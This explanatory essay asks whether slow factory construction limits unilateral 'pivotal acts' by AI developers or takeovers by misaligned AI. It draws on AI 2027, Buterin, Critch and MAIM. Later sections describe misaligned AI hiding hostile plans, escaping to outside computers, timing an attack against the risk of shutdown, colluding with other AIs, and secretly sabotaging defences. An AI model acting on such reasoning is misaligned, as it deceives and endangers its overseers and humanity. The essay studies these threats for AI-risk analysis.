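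These percentages depend on the range chosen for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. The range ran from −0.3 to 0.5, which made five in every eight draws positive, and 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had a positive λ₁. A reader who doubts that AI progress feeds on itself so strongly would expect convergence much more often. The model also leaves out alliances and keeps the strength of copying constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers copied more intensively as they fell further behind, some of the gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead be very large but finite.

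The timing is also a problem for a pivotal act. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. For most of that time the follower would still have its own AI projects, any of which might build something dangerous. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would lead to military dominance.

### How close the leading developers are

The leads in late 2026 are short. On 26 November, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A month earlier, an older pair of models from the same two companies had shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google led two other rankings in the first week of November, one by a single point over Anthropic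 (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*).

The leading model also changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in July 2026 that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically led for about seven weeks. A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, since it may replace one leading model with another. Still, if the number of machines doubled every year, a seven-week head start would give a developer only 10% more machines than its nearest rival.

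Followers further back also trail by only months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) examines models that anyone can download. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best of these, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

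All these figures describe public models. The companies have better ones they have not released, so a company's actual lead could be longer than its lead in public models. Parekh notes that an unreleased OpenAI model already predicts text better, by OpenAI's own measure, than anything the company sells.

Today's leads may also be a poor predictor of the leads after AGI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The first developer whose AI can do all its research might pull away from competitors that are now level with it. In Sytsma's model, λ₁ would have turned positive for that developer first.

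### Why a company loses more than a state

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, or by lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all the highest-quality cognitive work, but it would also need to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before another company caught up.

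The world's stock of productive capital is about $400 trillion. Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and then has nine months left. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the company would have to double its machines every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if everyone else's capital stopped growing.

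Davidson would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI. In a later note he finds it more plausible, because the company might by then have used AI to improve its AI far beyond AGI. He still thinks the outcome is unlikely, though "surprisingly plausible". He points out that a company can coordinate itself better than a country and could more easily refuse trades that would give away its technology.

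A decisive act needs far less than half the world's capital, so these figures don't rule one out. But they show how much a company depends on fast doubling to make up for its small size. It also depends on its host state and suppliers, and each extra year of construction gives them more time to withdraw support.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose picture of gradual change was Kokotajlo's starting point, makes a similar distinction between states and companies. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in his review, Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily. According to Kokotajlo, he does not think the same of smaller entities such as corporations. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight its government if it can take the government over through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". If that worked, the company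 would control a state's industry and no longer be limited by its own size.

A large state or bloc already has an industrial base, so it can get through the slow early doublings using its own land, power stations and police, without having to find investors who will wait. A group that includes the United States and its allies would start with more than half of world output, a share that a lone company would need to double monthly to reach. The group's main difficulty is stopping its own firms from spreading the technology, and slow construction makes that harder by giving copiers more time.

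Even if the physical build-up is slow in the first few years, that does not ensure a balance of power. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months. If the number of machines doubled every year, a lead of that length would give the leading country 1.5 times as many machines as an equally large rival. If the doubling time later fell to two months and the rival stayed seven months behind, the leader would have eleven times as many.

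## How rivals and governments can respond during the build-up

A developer that is ahead in both AI and machines can still fail if somebody stops it before the machines are ready. The response time R has three parts. Others have to notice the build-up, decide that it is a threat, and then do something that works. If an opponent needs times n, d and a for these, then

**R = the smallest n + d + a among all opponents able to stop the project**

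Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's own government would notice after a year, take two months to decide and act within days. A foreign state with better spies would notice after six months, but would need a year to decide whether to risk a war and another month to act. R is then about fourteen months, because the developer's own government would act first despite noticing later.

### How a build-up becomes visible

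A large project leaves traces long before it makes anything. The developer has to raise billions of dollars, so investors or accountants learn about it. It orders unusual machines from suppliers who may have only a few customers. It applies for permits, clears land, connects to the power grid and hires many people. The commenter anonymousaisafety expected some of the technicians to get drunk in a bar and boast about their nanobots. A developer that feared losing its grid connection could generate its own power, but anonymousaisafety pointed out that power plants need permits too.

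The best public evidence on how visible a build-up would be comes from data centres, which are comparable in size to the factories that a decisive act would need and go through the same permits and building work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation finds and measures data centres, mostly from public information. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and social media posts. If these give only a rough location, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a cleared area there with buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for one of Meta's.

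An observer looking from above can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse by its large cooling units, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. The generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may include the owner's name, the address and blueprints. Researchers can also estimate a site's power from its cooling fans. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

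Epoch AI now covers 96 AI data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of computing capacity, an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power (range 30% to 79%). Distance does little to hinder this monitoring. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a 170-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia and projects its growth to 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Land clearing is visible in free satellite images, so someone watching the right place could have more than a year's warning.

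However, with 46% coverage, the researchers have probably missed about half, even though few of the owners were trying to hide. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to overlook. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet it has no obvious cooling fans outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hiding a facility with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult but not impossible. Such a facility draws about 130 megawatts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors large enough to supply that. A navy could perhaps power a secret site this way, but a company would struggle to do so.

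Factories are harder to interpret than data centres. Cooling equipment identifies a data centre, but a plant making household robots may look the same from above as one making robots to raid other people's data centres. Satellites can reveal the building, but outsiders need documents or people to learn its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites among the methods governments can use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence, anonymous channels for whistleblowers, and interviews with researchers and those close to them.

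The second of these papers also points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Outsiders are therefore least likely to see the design work, which is the part a superintelligence can speed up most, so faster design would hardly shorten the time during which the project was exposed.

The longer the build-up takes, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each month brings a 5% chance that somebody leaks or discovers the plan (another invented figure), a six-month project has a 74% chance of staying secret, a two-year project 29%, and a three-year project 16%. The monthly risk would probably also rise as the project hired more people.

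### What others can do about it

Competitors can hire away the project's engineers. anonymousaisafety expected them to offer perhaps $2 million a year, and recalled Google's lawsuit against Uber over a leading self-driving-car engineer. Hiring engineers away slows the project and helps the competitor learn what to copy. The competitor may then have similar machines by the time the developer plans to act, although copying doesn't stop the developer.

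The developer's own government has stronger powers. It can send inspectors, refuse a permit, hold up imported parts, cut off the electricity or take over the site. Even the milder measures can slow the build-up. If a part on the critical path arrives six months late, the build-up time B grows by as much as six months. Foreign governments can spy, sabotage equipment, pressure suppliers and, as a last resort, use missiles.

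Governments can use some of these powers quickly, as the United States did in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government sent the company an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

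The government acted on rather thin evidence. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could do the same. Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

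For a company on American soil, then, d and a can be a matter of days. The case is less informative about n, because Anthropic had announced the model publicly. The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop the company's research or construction. A developer with a secret factory might go unnoticed for much longer, but it could hardly count on a slow, careful inquiry once the government became suspicious.

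### What the intention alone does

A developer may also provoke a response before it builds anything. Andrew Critch argued this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay about projects that plan to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Such a project has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects these employees to distrust other institutions, which will then not want to work with them. He also expects the employees to begin distrusting one another as the project grows, because new ones will question the plan and old ones will leave for other jobs.

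People who leave the project take their knowledge of the plan with them. Competitors who hear of the plan learn that the project is willing to violate their property rights and that the winner of the race may take everything. They may also fear for their physical safety. Critch thinks fear and competition will make everyone, including the project, more desperate and less careful about safety. If the project ever gets a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before others can shut them down or prepare a defence.

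Critch thinks humanity should develop technology, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, that can destroy computer hardware in an emergency to shut down a dangerous AI. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build it. He also says that no successful AI laboratory seemed to have the intention he was criticising.

Critch doesn't mention factories, but slow construction makes the argument considerably stronger. Almost nobody would have time to resign and talk if the work took a weekend, but if it takes four years and a tenth of the remaining original staff leave each year, about a third will have left by the end. The temptation to act rashly also lasts longer. A team that has finished half its machines and hears a rumour that the police are coming might well use what it has.

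One commenter on LessWrong suggested that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a responsible team that happens to find itself able to commit one should do so. Competitors would then have no plan to fear during the years of research. This works only if the opportunity arrives suddenly. If the act requires factories, the team has to decide to build them and keep that intention throughout construction.

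Another commenter accepted that the intention would cause trouble but argued that lone action should be compared with getting all the major governments to act together. The commenter considered lone action more achievable by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for other people's reactions. A long build-up makes that hard to believe, because others would have years to react. But it doesn't make the governments any better at cooperating, so both plans could be very unlikely to work.

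### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter rivals from bidding for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last step, physical attacks on data centres. Barnett and Scher think something like this could arise by default, since states have often sabotaged one another's military projects.

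The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that the resemblance is poor. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, and it is unclear which one should trigger an attack. A state might not see a rival's project or understand how dangerous it was. If the state did attack, the rival could rebuild the data centre or train the model elsewhere. An attack would also risk nuclear escalation. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

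Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is closer to the American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attacker acts first, and so does not depend on retaliation. They propose fully automated AI research as the line that no state should cross, and they think a threat can deter without being precise. One complaint is that people regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change once governments understand the danger.

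Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to David Abecassis, who fears that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could interfere. They answer that most projections put it at months to years. Even if Abecassis is right, slow construction gives other states a second chance to interfere, because the new AI still lacks the machines it needs for domination. By then, wrecking one data centre may achieve little, since the developer will have copies of the model elsewhere. The new factories and their suppliers would be better targets. They take a long time to replace, so each successful attack would delay the developer further.

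Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a different criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. This is a serious problem for deterrence, but it matters less to the argument from slow construction, which requires only that sabotage cause delay. Iran did not give up enrichment after Stuxnet, but the programme's opponents gained some time and tried again.

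The danger of war is harder to address. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that covert sabotage may stop working as AI improves surveillance and computer security. States could then threaten one another only with missiles, which would be very unstable. In work for RAND, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*), and Frelinger and Mueller likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

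Most of these difficulties apply to foreign states. A government can stop a company in its own territory without bombing anything or risking nuclear retaliation. So the greatest threat to a lone developer is usually its home government, and the argument is weakest if that government does nothing.

### Ordinary business and dependent governments

A developer's home government might do nothing because it sees nothing unusual. If AI sets off an industrial boom, hundreds of companies will be building robot factories and power plants, and one more will not attract attention. Even today, Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a data centre, because the rental agreements are secret. A developer could run a real robot business, sell most of what it made and quietly keep the rest. Its suppliers and most of its staff would have nothing to leak. If a software update could turn the robots into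 guards or soldiers, the factory would be an ordinary robot factory until the developer acted.

A developer could disguise its build-up as part of a commercial boom. This is probably the best objection to the claim that others will respond in time, because they might not notice until the build-up was almost complete. The build-up would be harder to disguise if decisive action needed machines with no commercial use, or a stockpile too large to explain. A boom would also give other people factories, so a government that noticed late might still be able to counter the developer with machines of its own. It could not do this if the developer had the only automated industry in the country. The argument would then depend more on how widely industry had spread than on how closely anyone was watching.

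Governments can also notice a build-up and still respond slowly. In 2022, a commenter who defended pivotal acts pointed out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its risks are much easier to understand than those of AI. The Fable 5 order shows that officials can act within days when they already have the legal power and the company obeys. Passing a new law or agreeing on a joint policy with other countries takes far longer. A long build-up allows time for some of this, but governments may waste that time.

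Dependence is more worrying because it grows with time. According to Sobhan, a small group of American cybersecurity firms were the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 during the shutdown. If a government's own defences rely on a developer's AI, switching it off would harm the government too, and after several more years of construction that harm may be too great to accept. In this respect a slow build-up favours the developer. But a government abroad may instead try to avoid depending on the developer. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI.

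### When a state joins the project

A government that discovers the build-up may decide to join it. The developer then gains land, electricity, secrecy laws and an army to guard the site, which shortens B. The government, previously the developer's most dangerous opponent, also drops out of the formula for R. That leaves only foreign states, which must decide whether stopping the project is worth a war with the government protecting it.

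A developer acting together with a state is no longer acting unilaterally, so the argument from slow construction is much weaker against it. The two together might still gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. People in other countries would have little reason to find this more acceptable than domination by a company. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

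The dispute over Fable 5 ended in closer cooperation between Anthropic and the government. The company promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work beside their evaluators, and a large amount of computing power for government research. Much of this would make it harder for the company to run a secret project, and none of it amounts to a joint bid for dominance. But the episode shows how quickly a government can go from restricting a developer to working with it. In a build-up lasting years, officials would have plenty of time to consider whether to stop the machines or take ownership of them.

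## Whether the same delay holds back a misaligned system

If slow construction gives governments time to stop a developer, it may also give them time to stop a rogue AI. The commenter anonymousaisafety made this argument in 2022, writing that "the same bootstrapping must occur first" whether an unsafe AI is trying to break free or an aligned one is attempting a pivotal act. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought at least partly agree about the unsafe AI. They note that many routes to an AI takeover depend on new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth would bring the danger closer.

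If slow construction delays both the aligned and the misaligned system, unilateral action is less likely to succeed but also less urgent, because a careless rival's AI would need years too. If it delays only the aligned system, the developer can't act in time and the danger is as close as ever, which is worse than if factories were quick to build. So it matters a good deal whether the two systems face the same delay, and they may not, even if both would use the same factories.

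### What a misaligned system has to build

How much the system has to build depends on what it is trying to do. The last row of this table shows the lone protective act for comparison.

| Aim | What it needs | Delay from slow construction |
|---|---|---|
| Escape correction by its developers | Computers it can rent or break into | Hardly any |
| Do great damage, whether or not it survives | Perhaps one laboratory | Probably short |
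| Rule people who keep its machines running | Weapons, or enough human supporters | Uncertain |
| Outlive humanity | Power, mines, chip factories and robots to run them | Long, unless existing stocks last |
| Stop every dangerous AI project without harming others | Machines to find, disable and watch every site | Long |

When an AI escapes to outside computers, its developers lose their easiest way to retrain it or switch it off, though the escape itself is not a catastrophe. The AI may need little more than a pathogen to cause large-scale damage, but surviving that damage would be harder for it. In a January 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would die too. AI Impacts adds that an AI could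 not be confident of running its whole supply chain until it had tested every part.

Cotra thinks AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in Asterisk, gives a median of 50 years. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. If he is right, an AI that wants to survive will depend on people for a long time.

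But the wait could be much shorter. An AI doesn't need a chip factory on the day it attacks if it is confident of building one before its chips wear out. It could also collect the chips and solar panels people left behind. One LessWrong commenter said an AI would need at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots about as capable as people. Another replied that robots and solar panels would themselves fail within weeks or months without the industry that maintains them. Nobody knows how long this equipment would last, or how quickly an AI could replace it.

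An AI could also take control without killing everyone. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly hold the world securely while still relying on people for important physical work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. If automation reduced that number to thousands, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts the number will fall that far, because the jobs are scattered. A mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work still needs somebody in Chile. A misaligned AI could at least threaten its workers, which a developer trying to protect everyone shouldn't do.

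### How long it can afford to wait

A developer in a race has to finish before its lead runs out, but a misaligned AI may have no such deadline. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI would resemble the Go program AlphaGo, which maximised its chance of winning rather than its speed. Tallinn therefore gave some weight to "slow motion doom". Yudkowsky accepted the reasoning but expected the AI to conceal every hostile step, so people would see nothing unusual while it raised its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. It would strike, killing everyone within a few seconds, once waiting for more certainty gained it less than it lost as the expansion of the universe carried distant galaxies out of its reach.

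Yudkowsky imagined people spending perhaps a week in this condition, because he assumed the AI had fast nanotechnology. By the same reasoning, the wait could last years if the AI needs factories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an AI that wants to tamper with its own reward signal would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over, or risk being shut down. In that case, slow construction would postpone the attack without making it less likely.

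Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developers might retrain it, replace it with a newer model or discover what it is planning. Yudkowsky agreed that it would act sooner if people were about to switch on a competing superintelligence. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the AI as choosing between continuing to work under human oversight, with some probability of shutdown, and accepting a one-time loss to take control.

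A simpler calculation brings in construction time. Let h be the chance each month that the AI loses its opportunity, w₀ its chance of success if it attacks today, and w its chance after a build-up of B months. If it cares only about winning, it should wait when

**(1 − h)ᴮ × w > w₀**

Suppose that h, the chance each month that the AI is stopped, is 2%, and that the AI is sure to win once its machines are ready. It has a 78% chance of lasting through a one-year build-up, so it should wait even if an attack now would have a 70% chance of success. It has only a 38% chance of lasting through a four-year build-up, so it should attack now if its chance of success is already higher than that.

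So slow construction can make an attack come sooner. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* argues that the first AGI might do best to attempt a takeover even with very poor odds. A failed attempt would be about the clearest warning people could get, unless the failure was itself a disaster. But if people trust the AI and no competitor is close, h is almost zero, and the AI can wait as long as it takes to build the factories.

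### Factories that people build willingly

A trusted AI may not need to hide its factories, because people will build them for it. The most detailed example is AI 2027, an imagined scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It isn't evidence that this will happen. They wanted a concrete story, and AI 2027 gives their own median dates as 2028 to 2035, mostly later than the title suggests.

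In September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI is working against it. A whistleblower leaks the memo, and the public is furious. A committee of executives and officials still votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, largely because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor becomes an adviser to senior officials.

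In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AIs plan production and the usual regulations don't apply. Investors contribute trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the very high pay, and the AIs direct them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, which is close to the estimates by Forethought and Binder. Trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow somewhat faster.

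The scenario therefore doesn't depend on unusually quick factories. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to share power, and the single AI that replaces them "waits unusually long (by human standards)" before it attacks in mid-2030. The scenario puts the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control at December 2027, so the two and a half years of construction that follow don't make people safer. At that point in 2027, the AI could perhaps have launched a coup, but people might still have been able to switch it off, so it preferred to keep gaining influence.

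AI 2027 says its story would still make sense without superhuman persuasion, if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. People would have their own reasons to build the factories, since, as Rodriguez summarises Kokotajlo's view, whoever builds such an economy first gains enormous economic and military advantages. The complete failure of monitoring is easier to doubt, because it happens after OpenBrain lets the suspect AI run its cybersecurity and lets the successor design much of the system meant to watch it. A more careful company could refuse to do either.

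### Delay before and after a warning

Satellites can reveal the new factories, but in AI 2027 people regard them as signs of prosperity and national strength. If a build-up takes time B, and people with the authority to stop it recognise the danger after time W, they have B − W to act, or no time if W is longer than B. A one-year build-up with a warning on the first day therefore leaves more time to act (a year) than a four-year build-up with a warning after three and a half years (six months).

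People can have evidence of misalignment without recognizing it. The leaked memo appears before the zones exist, so OpenBrain's committee has the whole build-up in which to act, but wastes that time. The company then makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Yudkowsky predicted something similar in 2021. He thought an AI might plot openly before it learned to hide its plans, and that its operators would then congratulate themselves on having cured it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in alignment could make companies and governments complacent. It also reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in charge.

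*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) discusses a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the comments, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about the value of delay. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs would lose if they were six months behind a misaligned one. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine because both physical infrastructure and a takeover would take years. Davidson seems right if an aligned AI exists and people listen to it. But Kokotajlo also worried that the first company might merge with its rivals or drive them out of business. Its misaligned AI would then develop everyone's defences and could secretly do a bad job on the important ones.

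Davidson suggested that the company could test for sabotage by asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that it would convince enough people, because bad faith is hard to distinguish from a reasonable difference of opinion, though he accepted that this would be different if everyone at the company already distrusted the AI. Davidson thought it unlikely that a company would run the test. It would take little effort given the danger, but a company that trusts its AI has little reason to do it.

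Governments could also choose to create delay. In *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. People know what a deliberate delay is for and can use the time, whereas a delay caused by a shortage of robots helps only those who are already worried.

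### An aligned system with the same permission

An aligned AI could also win people's cooperation, which would speed it up about as much as it would a misaligned one. In the other ending of AI 2027, the company slows down after the memo, goes back to a kind of AI whose reasoning it can read, and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, which designs robots at superhuman speed but still has to wait for equipment. Converting a tenth of America's car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month, and with the government's help the company expects to reach a million a month by mid-2028.

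However, if the governments, investors and workers who help a developer build all know what the robots are for, the developer is no longer following the unilateral plan. The project is closer to the shared effort that Critch recommends in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, and those helping can set conditions or withdraw. A developer that announced its intention to shut down every other AI project by force would probably get very few permits. If it hid that intention, it would be deceiving people just as a misaligned AI would, and the plan would still be unilateral because they would have agreed to the robots but not to the act.

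The slower ending of *AI 2027* is a doubtful case of consent. America and China sign a popular peace treaty, but it conceals a private bargain between their AIs. Around 2030, those AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government, which had agreed to the treaty but not to its own overthrow. The authors endorse neither ending. *AI 2040* comes closer to real consent. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a verified agreement between the two countries that allows about a decade to solve alignment and spread power widely, and keeps the whole process reversible.

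### When the symmetry holds

anonymousaisafety's claim is most convincing for an AI that everyone already knows to be dangerous. Suppose that it has escaped, wants to survive and can get help only through threats or fraud. It has to order parts under false names, wait for them to arrive and hide its factory from every government, much as a lone developer would. Delay then favours its opponents, provided that they have computers and weapons it doesn't control.

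A misaligned AI that is willing to die with its victims can act sooner than the developer, because it can skip most of the construction. If simple laboratory work can produce self-copying nanomachines, both sides can act quickly, and the developer again has both a reason to act urgently and the ability to do so.

A misaligned AI that people trust may need as much construction time as the developer, but only the developer is in a hurry. For anyone worried about a careless rival, the important date is therefore when governments begin to rely on the rival's AI, which could be years before its robots are ready.

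## Defensive technology and the gradual hardening of society

The years before anyone's robots are ready help only if people use them. One proposal is to spend them on *defensive technology*, which makes attacks fail or do less harm without giving its owner much power to attack. Examples are air filters, software without exploitable flaws, and tests that detect a new disease early. As more people adopt these defenses, society becomes harder to overwhelm without any developer having to shut the others down.

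Slow construction should help society strengthen its defences in two ways. An attacker who has to build machines can't go from a capable AI to overwhelming force in a week, so others have time to prepare. And if the leading developers stay only weeks or months apart, others can prepare with AI nearly as good as the attacker's.

Slow construction also delays defenders, because they need factories too. If everything takes four times as long to build, so do their filters. The delay helps them only when protection is easier to make than the weapon, or when they start first. For example, manufacturers already sell germ-killing lamps, but nobody has made a machine that seeks out GPUs. An engineered virus reverses the advantage, because the attacker may need only one laboratory while the defender has to fit out every large building.

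### Buterin's case against an easy victory

Vitalik Buterin made a hopeful case for defence in *My response to AI 2027*, a July 2025 essay that Kokotajlo reposted on LessWrong with comments. Buterin expects AI to advance more slowly than in the scenario, but he mostly accepts its pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

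He applies this first to disease. In the scenario's darker ending, the AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin lists three kinds of protection and guesses how much each would reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut it fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay at home, might cut it threefold. Strengthening the immune defences of the airways might cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together these give

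**4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18**

so each infected person would infect about one-eighteenth as many others. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles from spreading. The usual estimate is that a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut brings that down to one or fewer, and the outbreak dies out. With a tenfold cut, at the bottom of his range, each case would still infect more than one other person, so measles would keep spreading unless people were also vaccinated.

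The three factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that everyone gets all three protections. If a measure cuts transmission k-fold but covers only a share c of it, a fraction 1 − c(1 − 1/k) remains. The combined reduction shrinks quickly as coverage drops, assuming the three measures have equal coverage and work independently.

| Coverage of each measure | Overall cut in transmission |
|---|---|
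| 100% | 18-fold |
| 90% | 11-fold |
| 75% | 6-fold |
| 50% | 3-fold |

Buterin also wants equipment that reads the genetic material in the environment and recognises new viruses. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this because they look for known sequences. He thinks that with enough of this equipment, a pathogen could hardly spread worldwide unnoticed, even one that was harmless until combined with something else.

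He thinks a biological war fought with AI would still be extremely dangerous, and his figures don't cover tiny killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). But he expects a high chance of even partial failure to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose by attacking. An AI that expects much better defences in four years, however, has a reason to attack before they are ready.

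Buterin concludes that a leader's ability to overwhelm everyone else is a "knob" that policy can turn. He would turn it down by slowing the most advanced AI (perhaps through a treaty on hardware), requiring AI companies to be more open, and spreading AI capabilities widely enough that nobody gets far ahead. He particularly distrusts the plan to build one dominant AI and ensure it is aligned, because if the alignment fails, nobody else could respond. The same criticism applies to a unilateral pivotal act, which requires someone to gain that kind of dominance.

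### Who supplies the defences

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of those authorities. Second, that AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. Third, it must not dominate public debate so completely that people see no need to protect themselves. Buterin is unsure whether the first condition will hold, since governments might all come to depend on one supplier. To help meet the third, he proposes AI that runs on people's own devices and warns them of manipulation. He thinks this could help even if few people adopted it, as long as the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions did.

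The alignment researcher Abram Demski shared Kokotajlo's worry that a misaligned AI would do a bad job on everyone's defences, since the best AIs in the scenario are all allied. Demski doubted that having more companies would solve this, because even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, expected that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one to oppose them, they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. One reader thought that an AI might do better by siding with people. For example, it could ask for 80% of all future resources in return for defeating two other AIs, instead of the third it would get by joining them. Another reader answered that people could not enforce such a deal or check that the AI was keeping it.

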